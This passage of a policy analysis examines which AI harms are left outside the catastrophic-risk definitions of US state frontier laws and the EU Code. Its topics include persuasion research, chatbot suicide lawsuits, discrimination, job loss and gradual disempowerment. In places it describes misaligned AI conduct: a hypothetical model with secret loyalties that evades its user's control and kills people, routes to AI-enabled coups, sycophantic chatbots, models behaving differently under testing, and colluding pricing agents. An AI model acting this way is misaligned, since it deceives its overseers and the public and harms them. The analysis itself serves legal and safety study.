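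A chatbot that flatters its users into delusions doesn't fit the manipulation category well either. The harm may be large, but the word "strategic" in the definition suggests that someone, or at least the model, is pursuing an aim. If the flattery is an accidental result of training the model to please people, the harm fits better under public mental health, where the company has to decide whether the risk is systemic.

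None of this conduct is on the state lists, even if the fake personas swung a national election. The EU category overlaps with the state lists mainly on large frauds that a model commits without human supervision, which the state laws cover as theft by false pretense.

### Why companies and governments disagree about persuasion

| Instrument | Is persuasion or manipulation a category? |
|---|---|
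| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Yes, persuasion, with levels from low to critical |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | No |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No, removed |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Yes, always assessed |
| Google DeepMind's framework, since September 2025 | Yes, harmful manipulation |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois | No |

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would handle persuasion outside its framework, through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The decision fits the criteria it adopted at the same time, because the gradual spread of false beliefs through a population is hard to measure and neither immediate nor obviously irreversible.

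There is a reasonable argument that influence operations are better dealt with by watching accounts than by testing models, because most people would do no harm with a model that can write a moving speech, while a network of 5,000 accounts posting the same lies is visibly a problem. But a company can monitor only the people who use its own service. It can't detect someone running a model with published weights on a private computer, so a developer might want to know how persuasive a model is before releasing its weights.

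Removing the persuasion category also removed a limit on deployment, which OpenAI's explanation doesn't address. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not deploy a model that scored high on persuasion after safeguards, and it had already rated some of its 2024 models medium, one level below. Rules against misuse set no comparable threshold for blocking a release.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It had already signed the Code, so it needed a manipulation tier in any case. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed and must assess manipulation for the European market, though neither company's voluntary policy has a category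 for it.

SB 53's list leaves out persuasion, which the Assembly committee had discussed at length, and free speech is a likely reason. The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political persuasion, including much that is false or misleading, so a state that required developers to make their models less persuasive about politics would probably lose in court.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court than bans on speech, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish an assessment of manipulation would raise a similar question, because the company would have to explain which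 kinds of influence it considers harmful. A duty to publish an assessment of weapons risk is much easier to defend, because nobody seriously disputes that nerve agents are harmful.

EU law also protects free expression, but it allows proportionate limits on it more readily. The Code addresses the tension partly by using the word "distortion", which is narrower than persuasion, and partly by including risks to freedom of expression among its examples. A signatory that trained its model to refuse every request about elections might reduce manipulation but create a risk to free expression, which it also has to consider.

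### How persuasive models are

The evidence has become much stronger since OpenAI dropped the category. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford posted a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

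These are demanding comparisons, and the donations matter more than the debates because donors give up money, which moving a slider on a questionnaire doesn't require. The result also makes it harder to argue that persuasion is too speculative to track.

The study doesn't show that a model could swing an election. Its comparison is relative, so if a canvasser raised an average of $1 per person, a model would raise almost $3, and most people might still give nothing. Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign has to get strangers to start and continue a conversation. Donating once is also a smaller step than abandoning a political party, and voters hear from opponents, friends and the news as well. The paper was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

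*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), complicates the EU's reasoning. Almost 77,000 people took part in experiments with 19 models on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

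The loss of accuracy supports the Code's concern with deception, but the other results weaken its drafters' reasoning. If persuasive power comes more from training and instructions than from scale, someone with a modest model can obtain much of it, and manipulation is less clearly "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The case for treating manipulation as mandatory and discrimination as optional then rests more on how harmful manipulation could be than on the specificity condition that the drafters emphasized. The 2026 results may mean that newer models have pulled ahead, but outperforming human experts doesn't show how much better the best models are than cheaper ones.

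Signatories also need a measurable tier for each specified risk that their model hasn't reached, which is difficult for manipulation. The strongest models may already have passed the natural choice, "as persuasive as a human expert", at least in one-to-one conversations. The next tier would have to describe influence over a whole population, which no company can safely test.

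## Harms that the lists leave without a legal duty

Many harms that fall outside the frontier AI laws are still covered by other laws. If a teenager kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to, SB 53 doesn't require the company to assess, publish or report anything about that harm, but his parents can sue for wrongful death.

Other laws have gaps too. Many apply to the company that uses a model but not to its developer, though often only the developer can remove the cause of the harm. Others apply only after somebody has been hurt, whereas the frontier laws require large developers to look for danger before release.

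### How the definition excludes a harm

The definition of catastrophic risk shared by California, New York and Illinois can exclude a harm in four ways:

- The model does something that isn't on the list. Ranking tenants unfairly, producing an abusive image and misreading a power grid's sensors are all missing from it.
- The harm is too small or of the wrong kind. A lost job, a stolen election or a humiliating picture counts for nothing, even if it affects 10 million people.
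- The harm doesn't come from a single incident, as with suicides that follow separate conversations.
- An express exclusion applies, such as the ones for lost share value and lawful federal activity.

Most of the omitted harms fail at least two of these tests, so adding them to the list would often create no legal duty. If a legislature added "encouraging suicide", for example, a developer would still have no catastrophic risk to assess unless a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

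### Psychological harm and suicide

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege in their complaint that over three months ChatGPT led him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius toward nihilism, and that it alerted nobody after he asked about ending his life, 23 days before he died. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that his lawyers also filed suits for two people who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The three suits include claims of product liability, negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and encouraging suicide.

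No court has tested these allegations, and suicide usually has several causes. But the number of people at risk is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, so the figure doesn't show how often the chatbot makes things worse. But if it responded badly to one in 1,000 of them, that would be 1,200 people a week.

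Product liability law reaches the developer most directly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old who died after allegedly following a ChatGPT plan to stop her seizure medication. Their lawyers cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which don't let users override the limit on reproducing copyrighted text but treat the guidance on medical advice as less binding. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and didn't build one for medical advice. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model Wan used.

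A lawsuit comes too late for the person who died, and the family has to prove that the product caused the death. OpenAI disputes causation. It blamed the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in 2025, on his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a family to do so. In October 2026 eight states filed suits accusing OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or a company's own framework. Consumer protection law isn't limited to those subjects, so it can cover a false assurance that a chatbot is safe for children.

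The newest laws apply to chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state statutes by September, three already in force and the rest due to take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, protections for minors and procedures for users in crisis. California's new version, Adam's Law, has the most demanding assessment requirements. A company must assess the risks to children before it offers them a new companion chatbot, and must by default limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, 2026). The law also requires independent child safety audits (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, 2026), which SB 53 doesn't require for any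 risk.

These duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT. If a five-person startup instead builds a companion app on another company's model, the startup has the duties. It can add a crisis procedure and a time limit, but it may be unable to retrain a model that agrees with whatever a lonely user says.

New York's law of October 2026 shows the mismatch. It prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" toward minors, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). Flattery is largely a product of training, but the ban applies to the operator, and the act defines neither word. Most of the new protections cover only minors. New York's older AI companion law requires protocols for suicidal users of any age, but it has no equivalent of California's risk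 assessment.

A frontier law could require developers to address risks to children. Utah's HB 286, whose computing and revenue thresholds were much like California's, would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

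### Discrimination

Suppose a tenant-screening service runs on a general-purpose model that gives lower scores to applicants with Nigerian names, and 2,000 families lose apartments as a result. The frontier laws don't apply, because scoring tenants isn't on the list and a refused lease isn't a death, an injury or property damage. The Fair Housing Act can make the landlords liable, and renters can also sue the seller of the scores. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. That case didn't involve a frontier model, and it is much less clear whether a court would hold the developer of an underlying general-purpose model responsible.

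Colorado came closest to giving developers a duty of their own. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management program and the impact assessments. From January 2027, it requires that people be told before an automated system helps decide on their job, home, loan or medical care, and that they get an explanation if the decision goes against them. They can also ask for a review by someone with authority to override the system.

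Developers of covered systems will still have to tell their customers about known limitations, training data and proper use. But the law excludes a general-purpose language model if its developer doesn't configure or market it for such decisions and prohibits that use in its terms. A developer that meets the first condition can therefore avoid the duty by adding a clause to its usage policy, though the exclusion seems sensible for a company that didn't know landlords were using its model. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that individuals can't sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

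Even Colorado's narrower law may face a federal challenge. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency doesn't have that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

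The EU's AI Act classes software for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk. Providers of this software will have to check their data for bias and arrange human oversight. Developers of the underlying models will have to give these providers documentation, but the high-risk rules don't require the developers to correct the bias.

### Sexual imagery and child abuse material

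In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X used xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of people so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI trains models above SB 53's threshold, but the act doesn't apply to this conduct because producing such images is not on its list, and the harm to the people in them is not physical injury or loss of property.

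Other laws on abusive sexual images are strong, at least against the people who make and share them. US federal law already banned child sexual abuse material, including realistic computer-generated images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

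The act applies to publishers and platforms, including X. If a small company released the weights of an image model and someone used it on a laptop to make pictures of a classmate, the act would apply to that person and to the site that hosted the pictures. It would not apply to the company, which could have filtered the training data or tested the model before releasing it. Frontier laws probably wouldn't cover this company even if they listed sexual imagery, because image generators rarely need anything like 10^26 operations to train.

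A developer that tests whether its model can produce child abuse material may commit a crime if the model produces it. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorized testers do this lawfully.

The EU goes further than the US here. The Code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks that signatories must consider, and the AI Act now prohibits AI systems that generate them. The ban covers companies that supply or use such systems, so it can apply to a developer that offers its own image tool.

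### Loss of jobs

An insurance company might replace 4,000 claims handlers with AI agents over two years. The agents do the work well and stay under human control, and the company breaks no contract. If the handlers lose a combined $1.5 billion in future wages, SB 53 still doesn't cover the loss. Handling claims isn't on its list, the law doesn't usually treat future wages as property, and two years of layoffs don't look like a single incident.

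Other American law mostly covers how employers carry out layoffs. The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut must also disclose in those notices whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. These disclosures could provide useful evidence, but an employer can blame weak demand, and companies that only stop hiring junior staff send no notice.

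The notice also comes from the employer, who may know little about what the developer's next model will do. If a developer knew a year in advance that its agents could handle 90% of insurance claims without help, none of these laws would make it tell workers, insurers or the state. In the EU, a signatory of the Code has to consider "economic security", and could decide that sudden mass unemployment was a systemic risk. Even then, it isn't obvious how a company should mitigate a risk that comes from its product working as intended.

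### Concentration of power and seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, is the best-known analysis of how AI could help someone take over a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a leader might no longer need them. The paper describes three routes. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could make a model secretly loyal to himself in a way that survives testing, so that it serves him even after others deploy it. Or a few people could keep the strongest models for cyberattack, weapons design and strategy to themselves.

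This depends on AI becoming far better than people at such work. A coup also needs physical force and enough public acceptance to last, which a capable model doesn't automatically provide. But secret loyalties can become dangerous even if parts of the scenario never come true.

The state laws cover some harms from models with secret loyalties. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has two engineers train the next model to secretly obey him. An army adopts the model, and on his signal it takes over a fleet of armed drones and kills 200 people. The model has evaded the control of its user, the army, and evading a user's control is the third item on SB 53's list. The deaths exceed the threshold and come from one incident, so a developer that could foresee this would have a catastrophic risk to assess.

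SB 53 bears on the preparation because a frontier AI framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification by "internal or external parties", according to AGORA's copy. Two engineers who secretly retrain a model are internal parties. But if the chief executive, who may also sign off on the framework, approves the change, the company could argue that it was authorized. A safety employee who discovered the model's secret loyalty could report it to the attorney general with protection from retaliation, which is probably the act's most useful protection in such a case.

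Suppose instead that a president uses a model to read officials' messages, identify those who might resist him and draft grounds for dismissing them. He replaces them with loyal software, then ignores an election result. Nobody is killed or injured, and no property is lost. The model does what its user wants, so it doesn't evade anyone's control. The definition therefore leaves this risk out, even though the exclusion for federal activity wouldn't protect an unlawful seizure of power.

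An AI company could gain more influence over policy than any elected body without breaking the law, by keeping its best model in-house and using it to outcompete firms in one industry after another. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover this outcome.

Other laws cover the extreme cases. Plotting to overthrow the government by force is a federal crime called seditious conspiracy, but that law applies to the plotters, and it could be enforced after a successful coup only if prosecutors still had the power to act. Antitrust law prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. It generally allows a company to dominate a market by having a better product, and it isn't designed to measure political influence. Neither law requires a developer to test its models for hidden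 loyalties.

Of these texts, only the EU Code mentions "concentration of power", and only among the risks to consider, so a signatory could find reasons to drop it. A systemic risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which fits a flaw in a widely used model better than a secret weapon kept inside one company. The AI Act's duties also depend mainly on placing a model on the EU market, so a model that never leaves the company may escape them. The people deciding whether the company's leadership could abuse its power would usually report to that leadership. The AI Office can reject their reasoning, but only if it knows the model exists.

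Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share dangerous capabilities among several groups instead of a few individuals. A company could voluntarily put all three into its framework, but the attorney general might not be able to enforce a promise to refuse help with bloodless coups, as with other promises that go beyond catastrophic risk.

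### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger without a plotter or a rebellious model. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions need people less.
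3. Any company or state that keeps people in charge for their own sake falls behind the ones that don't.
4. The losses reinforce one another. People with less economic power have less political power, for example, and then can't vote themselves the money or the rules that would restore it.

People could lose the ability to change the direction of their societies, even though they agreed to every step. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, until a society is too weak to absorb the next shock.

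Frontier AI laws do little to address a government's gradual dependence on AI. In a hypothetical city of 400,000 people, the council buys a model to forecast revenue, then another to decide which roads to repair, then a third to process benefits. After 12 years, nobody on the staff can prepare a budget without the models, and the councillors approve whatever they propose because they can't judge the alternatives. Residents still vote, but their choice of councillors has little effect on the city's decisions.

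This fails every main test in the state laws. The models did nothing on the list, nobody died, no property was lost, and there was never an incident. If any one test were removed, this would still fail the others.

The EU Code's loss-of-control entry seems closer to covering this harm, but it concerns people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". The council can shut down any of its models, though it could not then pay benefits. There is a good argument that this isn't a real ability to shut them down, but a company could reasonably read the entry as being about a model that resists control.

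The open track could cover the danger, since it includes risks to society as a whole and to democratic processes. But signatories assess the risks that stem from their own model, and here the harm comes from thousands of purchases from a dozen suppliers. Each supplier could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change almost nothing, because the council would buy another.

A few other laws preserve a human role in particular decisions. The EU's data protection regulation limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human. Colorado will let people ask a trained person to review an automated refusal. These rules keep a person in the position, but the example of the councillors, who hold all their formal powers, shows why that may not be enough.

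A legal duty for developers would be hard to write because people have long handed work to machines and experts, often to their benefit, and no agreed measure separates useful delegation from lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure the loss of influence, such as tracking how much of an economy depends on human labor. A developer could contribute data on how customers use its models, but no single company could measure the full extent of the loss.

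### Infrastructure that fails through error

Suppose an AI agent manages a regional power grid overnight without supervision. It mistakes a faulty sensor for an overload and disconnects three working transmission lines. The blackout spreads, 70 people die in hospitals and overheated homes, and burst pipes and ruined machinery cost $2 billion. The incident passes both the casualty and property thresholds, and no express exclusion applies. The state laws leave it out only because a mistake isn't on the list. The harm would count if a hacker's unsupervised model had disconnected the same lines.

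In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion. An error in a frontier model could spread in the same way if thousands of businesses depended on it.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* better covers the danger of a grid operator giving an unproven agent too much authority. It requires signatories to consider major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, and it lists unreliable performance and inappropriate use among the sources of systemic risk. The AI Act also makes a serious disruption of critical infrastructure a reportable incident. In the US, the operator is subject to mandatory reliability standards and might face penalties for giving the agent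 that authority.

Grid regulators can require an operator to keep a person on duty, but they can't easily make a developer in another state explain how often its model reports an emergency that doesn't exist. Product liability may help after an accident, particularly in the EU, where a revised directive treats software put on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product. In the US, a developer's contract with the grid operator may put much of the loss on the operator, and the injured residents have no contract with either.

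### Harm from many interacting systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. All three can happen even when testing each agent alone would reveal no fault.

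For instance, 500 hospitals might use purchasing agents built on models from six developers. A rumor of an anesthetic shortage reaches all of them on the same morning. Each agent sensibly orders three months' supply, the wholesalers run out, and 80 patients die in 30 cities. The state definition requires a single incident involving a frontier model that does something on the list, and none of these models does. Each agent also contributed very little to the shortage.

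Something similar has already happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to a large sell order and to one another, and American shares lost roughly $1 trillion within minutes before mostly recovering. If frontier models caused a crash like this, the exclusion for share value would remove most of the loss as well. Regulators responded to the 2010 crash with automatic pauses in trading, which don't require anyone to decide which program was at fault. The hospitals have no equivalent of the exchange that can impose these pauses.

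Competition law covers some collusion, but in the US a conviction for price-fixing requires an agreement. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without communicating. A court may find no agreement in such a case, even if customers overpay.

The Code goes further than the other texts by naming collusion, failed coordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory can test several copies of its own model together, but it usually can't test them with its competitors' unreleased models. The Code encourages companies to cooperate but doesn't specify who should run a joint test.

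### Which harms have no hook anywhere

| Harm | US frontier statutes | EU Code | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and psychological harm | No: conduct, separate incidents | Must consider; serious cases reportable | Chatbot statutes, product liability, consumer protection |
| Discrimination | No: conduct, kind of harm | Must consider | Discrimination law; notices in Colorado from 2027; EU high-risk rules |
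| Sexual imagery and child abuse material | No: conduct, kind of harm | Must consider | Criminal law, Take It Down Act, EU prohibition |
| Loss of jobs | No: conduct, kind of harm, usually no single incident | Must consider, as economic security | Layoff notices from employers |
| Violent seizure of power | Sometimes, if the model evades its user or kills unsupervised | Must consider; loss of control or cyber entries may apply | Criminal law, against the plotters |
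| Bloodless or lawful concentration of power | No: conduct, kind of harm | Must consider, if the model is covered | Antitrust, election and constitutional law, in part |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No: conduct, kind of harm, no incident | Fits the open track poorly | Rules that keep a human in some decisions |
| Infrastructure failure through error | No: conduct only | Must consider; serious disruption reportable | Safety rules for operators, product liability |
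| Interacting systems | Rarely | Named as a source of risk | Market safeguards; antitrust if there is an agreement |

Of these harms, only gradual loss of human influence triggers no real legal duty anywhere. No American law makes anyone assess it, report it or pay for it. In the EU, a signatory might have to consider it, but could dismiss it by pointing out that the harm doesn't stem from its own model. The rules on human directors and human review aren't triggered by this harm, because they apply whether or not people are losing influence.

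The laws that apply to concentration of power depend on how it happens. If someone uses force, criminal law applies, and the frontier statutes sometimes do too. If someone takes power illegally but without force, other laws apply to that person, but the developer has no duty. If the concentration is otherwise lawful, no US law applies unless a company breaks antitrust law, and the only duty in the EU is to consider it. Job losses are in nearly the same position. Employers must give notice, which in Connecticut must mention AI, but nobody has to assess the losses in advance or prevent them.

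Pending federal legislation could prevent states from changing this arrangement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Savings clauses would preserve general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy or use AI. A state could still pass another chatbot law, but it might not be able to require developers to report on hidden loyalties or forecast job losses. A revision outlined in November would let stricter state laws stand.

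Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). That division is sensible for harms the law already names, but it would make neither the states nor the federal government responsible for a harm such as a city council losing the ability to write its own budget.

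## Arguments for and against a narrow list, and how it can be changed

California's legislators did not overlook the harms that their definition leaves out, since the Assembly committee's own analyses discussed several of them. The case for a narrow list combines five claims, and few of its supporters rely on all of them:

- Some disasters are too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, so the law has to act before they happen. The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in 1984.
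- Developers can test a model for these dangers before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave this as a reason for their choice of categories.
- Other harms depend on how people use a model, so lawmakers should regulate the use. The drafters of the EU Code argued along these lines when they shortened their mandatory list.
- A longer list would have lost votes or spread attention too thinly. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who said Illinois's bill built on what lawmakers thought they could pass.
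- Legislatures can widen the list later. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticizes SB 53 on other grounds, thinks California's legislature probably could.

### Disasters too large to pay for

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* explains when the threat of lawsuits is not enough to make a company careful. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the value of what it owns. A $5 billion disaster and a $500 billion disaster would both bankrupt a developer worth $5 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Safety rules can require precautions whatever the company is worth.

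This is a strong argument for regulating help with engineered pandemics in advance, but it explains the state threshold less well. BP paid more than $60 billion for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, so the richest AI companies could probably pay for a disaster far above $1 billion. A developer just over the $500 million revenue cutoff for large developers might not be able to.

The same reasoning supports adding some of the omitted harms. No court could award damages against the leaders of a successful coup, and people who gradually lost influence over their government would have nobody to sue. The reasoning applies less well to individual suicides. Money can't make up for a death, but a large company can pay a family's claim, so it already has a financial reason to prevent suicides. That reason is weaker than it should be, because families find it hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

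The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed dealing with catastrophic risk through lawsuits, without a statutory list. In a 2024 paper he argued that courts should award punitive damages when a model does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the risk of disasters too large for it to compensate afterwards. But a jury would have to estimate how close the incident came to disaster, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a rogue agent did $200,000 of damage, that limit would keep the punitive award below $2 million, however bad the harm could have been.

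### Testability and importance

Critics of the companies' categories can accept that testing matters but object that it doesn't show which harms are worst. The companies also chose the categories themselves and have dropped some. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework 14 months before researchers reported that AI systems could out-persuade human experts.

The best reply is that a statutory list stops companies from dropping categories. Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer has a separate threshold for cyberattacks, but its SB 53 framework must cover unsupervised cyberattacks for as long as they pose a catastrophic risk. That is a good reason to have a list in the statute, but it applies equally to a longer list. SB 53 could have restored persuasion in the same way but did not.

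The state list also doesn't divide risks by whether developers can test for them. It includes evasion of control, although a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, and omits bias, which is easier to measure.

A Utah bill shows how a law could cover a harm without a capability threshold. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, would have required two plans from large developers. The public safety plan, for catastrophic risks, had to define thresholds, as in SB 53. The child protection plan, for companies with popular chatbots, needed no thresholds but had to explain how the company assessed and reduced risks to children, used outside testers and responded to incidents.

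This difference makes sense because a developer could simulate 10,000 conversations with distressed teenagers and publish how often the model encouraged self-harm, without deciding how intelligent a chatbot must be to endanger them. A plan without a threshold gives the company less guidance on when to hold a model back, but SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds, so the loss is smaller than it looks.

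### Regulating the use instead

It makes sense to regulate the landlord because a landlord knows which applicants were turned away and how much the software's score counted, and a developer usually doesn't.

The argument fails where no regulator oversees the use, as with the hospital purchasing agents that buy up a drug together, or where only the developer can fix the cause. But a duty on the developer isn't always the right remedy. If an AI agent does a claims handler's work well, the developer can prevent the job losses only by selling a worse product or not selling one at all.

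A more useful test is whether the developer can know or change something that the company using its model can't. By this test, the case for a duty is strong when a model flatters lonely users, because the startup that built the companion app can't retrain the model. The case is weak for the city council that forgets how to write a budget, since no single developer could see or prevent that. A duty to publish test results would also be much lighter than a duty to fix the problem, and would still let the startup compare models before choosing one.

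Leaving the omitted harms to other rules only works if the statute allows those rules. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, overrides local laws passed since the start of 2025 only if they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois act, as published by the General Assembly, gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, and that clause doesn't mention catastrophic risk. If Chicago required developers to test frontier models for racial bias, a court would probably strike the ordinance down, even though no part of the state act deals with bias. The city might still be able to regulate landlords who use the models.

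### Would a longer list have failed?

The voting record partly supports the political claim. Illinois's bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It was one of eight AI bills in a package, so lawmakers could pursue other harms without adding them to the definition. Utah's bill covered more, and on 6 March 2026 the legislature put it among the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

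It is hard to blame child safety for the bill's failure, though. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill, but the figure comes from the sponsor's side and deserves some caution. Deseret News (2026) reported that some of the state's AI policy experts feared Fiefia's bills might stifle progress and conflict with the Trump administration. The same objections apply to a state frontier law with the ordinary list. The White House's opposition may have mattered more than anything in the definition.

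SB 1047 also failed despite its short list, and it would have banned some releases, a heavier duty than any in SB 53. In Illinois, the argument was over audits. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, called them expensive. Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet said they would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations". Opponents therefore seem to have cared more about how heavy the duties were than how long the list was.

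Each harm added to the list means more assessments, more published summaries and more ways for companies to be penalized, so they would probably have fought a long list that carried SB 53's full duties. OpenAI told Illinois senators that a national standard should concentrate on the most capable models and the worst potential harms. Nobody knows how many votes SB 53 would have lost with a fifth or sixth category.

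The EU's Code, the usual counterexample to a narrow list, covers many more risks, but companies must treat only four of them as systemic and can often stop after considering the rest. This shows that lawmakers can combine a short mandatory list with a longer list of risks to consider, but not that a legislature could attach the full set of duties to 15 harms.

A longer list could also leave companies with less attention for each risk. If a framework had to cover 15 risks, a company might write a paragraph of standard wording for each and take staff away from testing for bioweapons risks. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring less work on the additional harms, as the EU did.

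### Closed lists and open ones

Supporters of closed lists also say these lists are easier to enforce, because a company can check its conduct against a fixed list and a prosecutor can show what it failed to assess. SB 53's list is less precise than this suggests, because courts have wide room to interpret terms such as "meaningful", "incident" and "expert-level". A closed list also makes it easier to argue that a harm falls just outside it.

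The drawbacks of an open clause depend on what the law requires when the clause applies. A company that misread SB 1047's clause on other grave harms could have released a model illegally. Under a disclosure law, a company that misread an open clause might do an unnecessary assessment or face a dispute over one it should have done. The EU's approach needs even less precision, because a signatory complies with the first step by considering a risk and recording its reasons.

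California's only major lawsuit over rogue AI agents so far doesn't support the case for a closed list. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition, which are far more open-ended than SB 53's definition. The closed list mainly helped establish that OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach.

### Who can change the definition

Legislatures can widen the list later because they can amend any statute, but the review clauses give them less help than a reader might expect.

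| Text | Who reviews it | First report due | May the reviewer recommend a new list? | Can it change the list itself? |
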